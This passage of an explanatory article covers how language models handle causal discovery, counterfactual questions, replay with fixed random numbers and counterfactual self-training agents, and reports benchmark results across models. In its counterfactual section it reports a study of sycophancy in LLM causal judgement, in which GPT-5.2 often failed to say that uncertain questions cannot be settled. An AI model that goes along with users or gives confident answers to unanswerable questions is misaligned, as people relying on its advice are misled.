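Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. CauTion's error counts varied little between models, but the counts for methods that rely on the language model alone varied widely. On Barley, LLM-BFS made 100 errors with Qwen3-8B, 121 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 459 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Another method, which shows the model a table of correlations and asks for the whole graph, made between 13 and 562 errors on Alarm, with the most errors coming from Llama 3.1 8B.

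A graph with fewer wrong arrows can still imply more wrong causal effects. Peng and his co-authors also counted the ordered pairs of variables for which each graph implies the wrong causal effect. On Win95pts, CauTion's graph was wrong for 343 of 5,700 pairs and GES's for 179 to 230, depending on which way its undecided arrows point. GES was therefore better for choosing adjustment sets on this network, even though it had more wrong arrows. On Insurance, CauTion was better by both measures.

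These are published networks, so the language models may have seen them in training. Peng and his co-authors also built a new network about airport delays, on which CauTion made 2 errors and the next best methods made 5. No model could have memorised this graph, but much of it is common knowledge, such as bad weather increasing the need to de-ice planes, so it doesn't test whether a model can help with new science.

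Doing well on this task requires knowledge of how things usually work. Advising a particular hospital would also require information about whether the doctors there consider severity when they prescribe. Both studies score arrows between listed variables, so they don't show whether a model would point out an unrecorded confounder such as immune strength.

### Answering a counterfactual

A correct answer to a counterfactual question follows Pearl's three-step procedure, which starts by inferring the circumstances from what happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that without a sound inference step, a supposed counterfactual is only an ordinary prediction phrased in causal language.

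The drug example shows how much this step matters. If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover. But under the equations given earlier, only 50 of the 140 untreated patients who didn't recover, or 36%, would have recovered on the drug. Their failure to recover is evidence of severe illness or bad luck, and both stay fixed when we imagine giving them the drug.

Recent models do well when a question supplies the causal system and has a definite answer. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examines CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about small causal systems, including questions on back-door adjustment and counterfactuals. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 reached 91.7% and GPT-5.5 reached 94.7%. GPT-5.5 scored at least 88% on each of the ten question types.

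Some counterfactual questions have no definite answer, as with the two smoking models that no experiment can tell apart, and a language model should then answer that the question can't be settled. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses 454 short cases to test whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this. On the benchmark's "Safety" measure for counterfactual questions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 20%. A newer model can therefore do well on CLadder's calculations and still judge uncertain cases worse than an older one.

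*The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces open-ended questions in which a changed premise has consequences over many steps. A good answer has to respect the premise and trace its effects. The question doesn't specify the whole causal system, so there may be more than one reasonable choice of what to hold fixed.

Training in simulated worlds avoids this difficulty because the equations are known. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a program finds every setting of the noise terms that fits the facts, applies the intervention to each, and rewards the model for naming any outcome that results. The reward doesn't depend on how likely that outcome is. In the firing squad with a nervous rifleman, the prisoner would have had a 9% chance of living if that rifleman had held his fire, but a model would earn the full reward for answering that the prisoner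 would have lived.

Answering such questions well could help an agent learn from its mistakes. But when it chooses a treatment for a new patient, it needs the 70%, not the 36%, so it also has to recognise which question it faces.

### Replaying a model with the same random numbers

A language model's advice depends partly on chance, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and a sampling program uses random numbers to pick one. If someone edits the prompt and runs the model again, the advice may change because of the edit or because of the new random numbers. Reusing the original random numbers isolates the effect of the edit.

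Suppose a model outputs "treat" with probability 60% under one prompt and 70% under another, and "wait" otherwise. The sampling program draws a number U between 0 and 1 and picks "treat" if U is below the probability. If the model output "treat" under the first prompt, U was below 0.6, so with the same U it would certainly have output "treat" under the second. A fresh run of the second prompt, with a new U, would give "wait" 30% of the time, which could make it seem that changing the prompt changed the answer.

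If nobody saved the random numbers, we can still infer something about them from the answer, but only if we know the sampling rule. A program that picks "treat" under the second prompt when U is above 0.3 also does so 70% of the time. Under that rule, half of the original "treat" answers would have become "wait". A common rule, Gumbel-max, adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. If the noise stays the same, another word can replace the original choice only if its probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the original word's.

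A replay shows how the model's advice depends on its prompt. It holds fixed the random numbers used to sample the model's output but not the patient's circumstances, so it doesn't show what would have happened to the patient under different advice.

### Training agents with counterfactual cases

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, train a model to write altered versions of a case. They use the usual definition of an intervention, in which every variable the action can't affect keeps its original value.

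The CF-Evolve system uses the same underlying model in three roles. A proposer suggests a change to the case and explains what it implies, a verifier checks whether the change is plausible, and a solver uses the explanation to reconsider the original case. Only the proposer receives training. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and MedGemma 4B.

An early version without this training made a faulty edit. The proposer wrote "Glucose: 150" and "Heart Rate: 80", and the system added these numbers to the patient's existing values, so glucose rose from 111 to 261 and heart rate from 69 to 149.

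Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 48 of 138 diagnosis questions correctly. With a trained proposer, it answered between 81 and 87 correctly in three training runs, and in each run it got at most two questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone. On 10,471 hospital cases, the chance that the solver gave a higher risk of death to a patient who died than to one who survived rose from 70% to 75%.

These scores measure the final answer to the original case, not whether the proposer kept the right facts fixed. CF-Evolve doesn't estimate a causal model, so nothing in it enforces the rule about unaffected variables. In the diagnosis test, the proposer edited the evidence rather than an action, so the improvement there is little evidence about interventions. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn causal models that restrict the edits.
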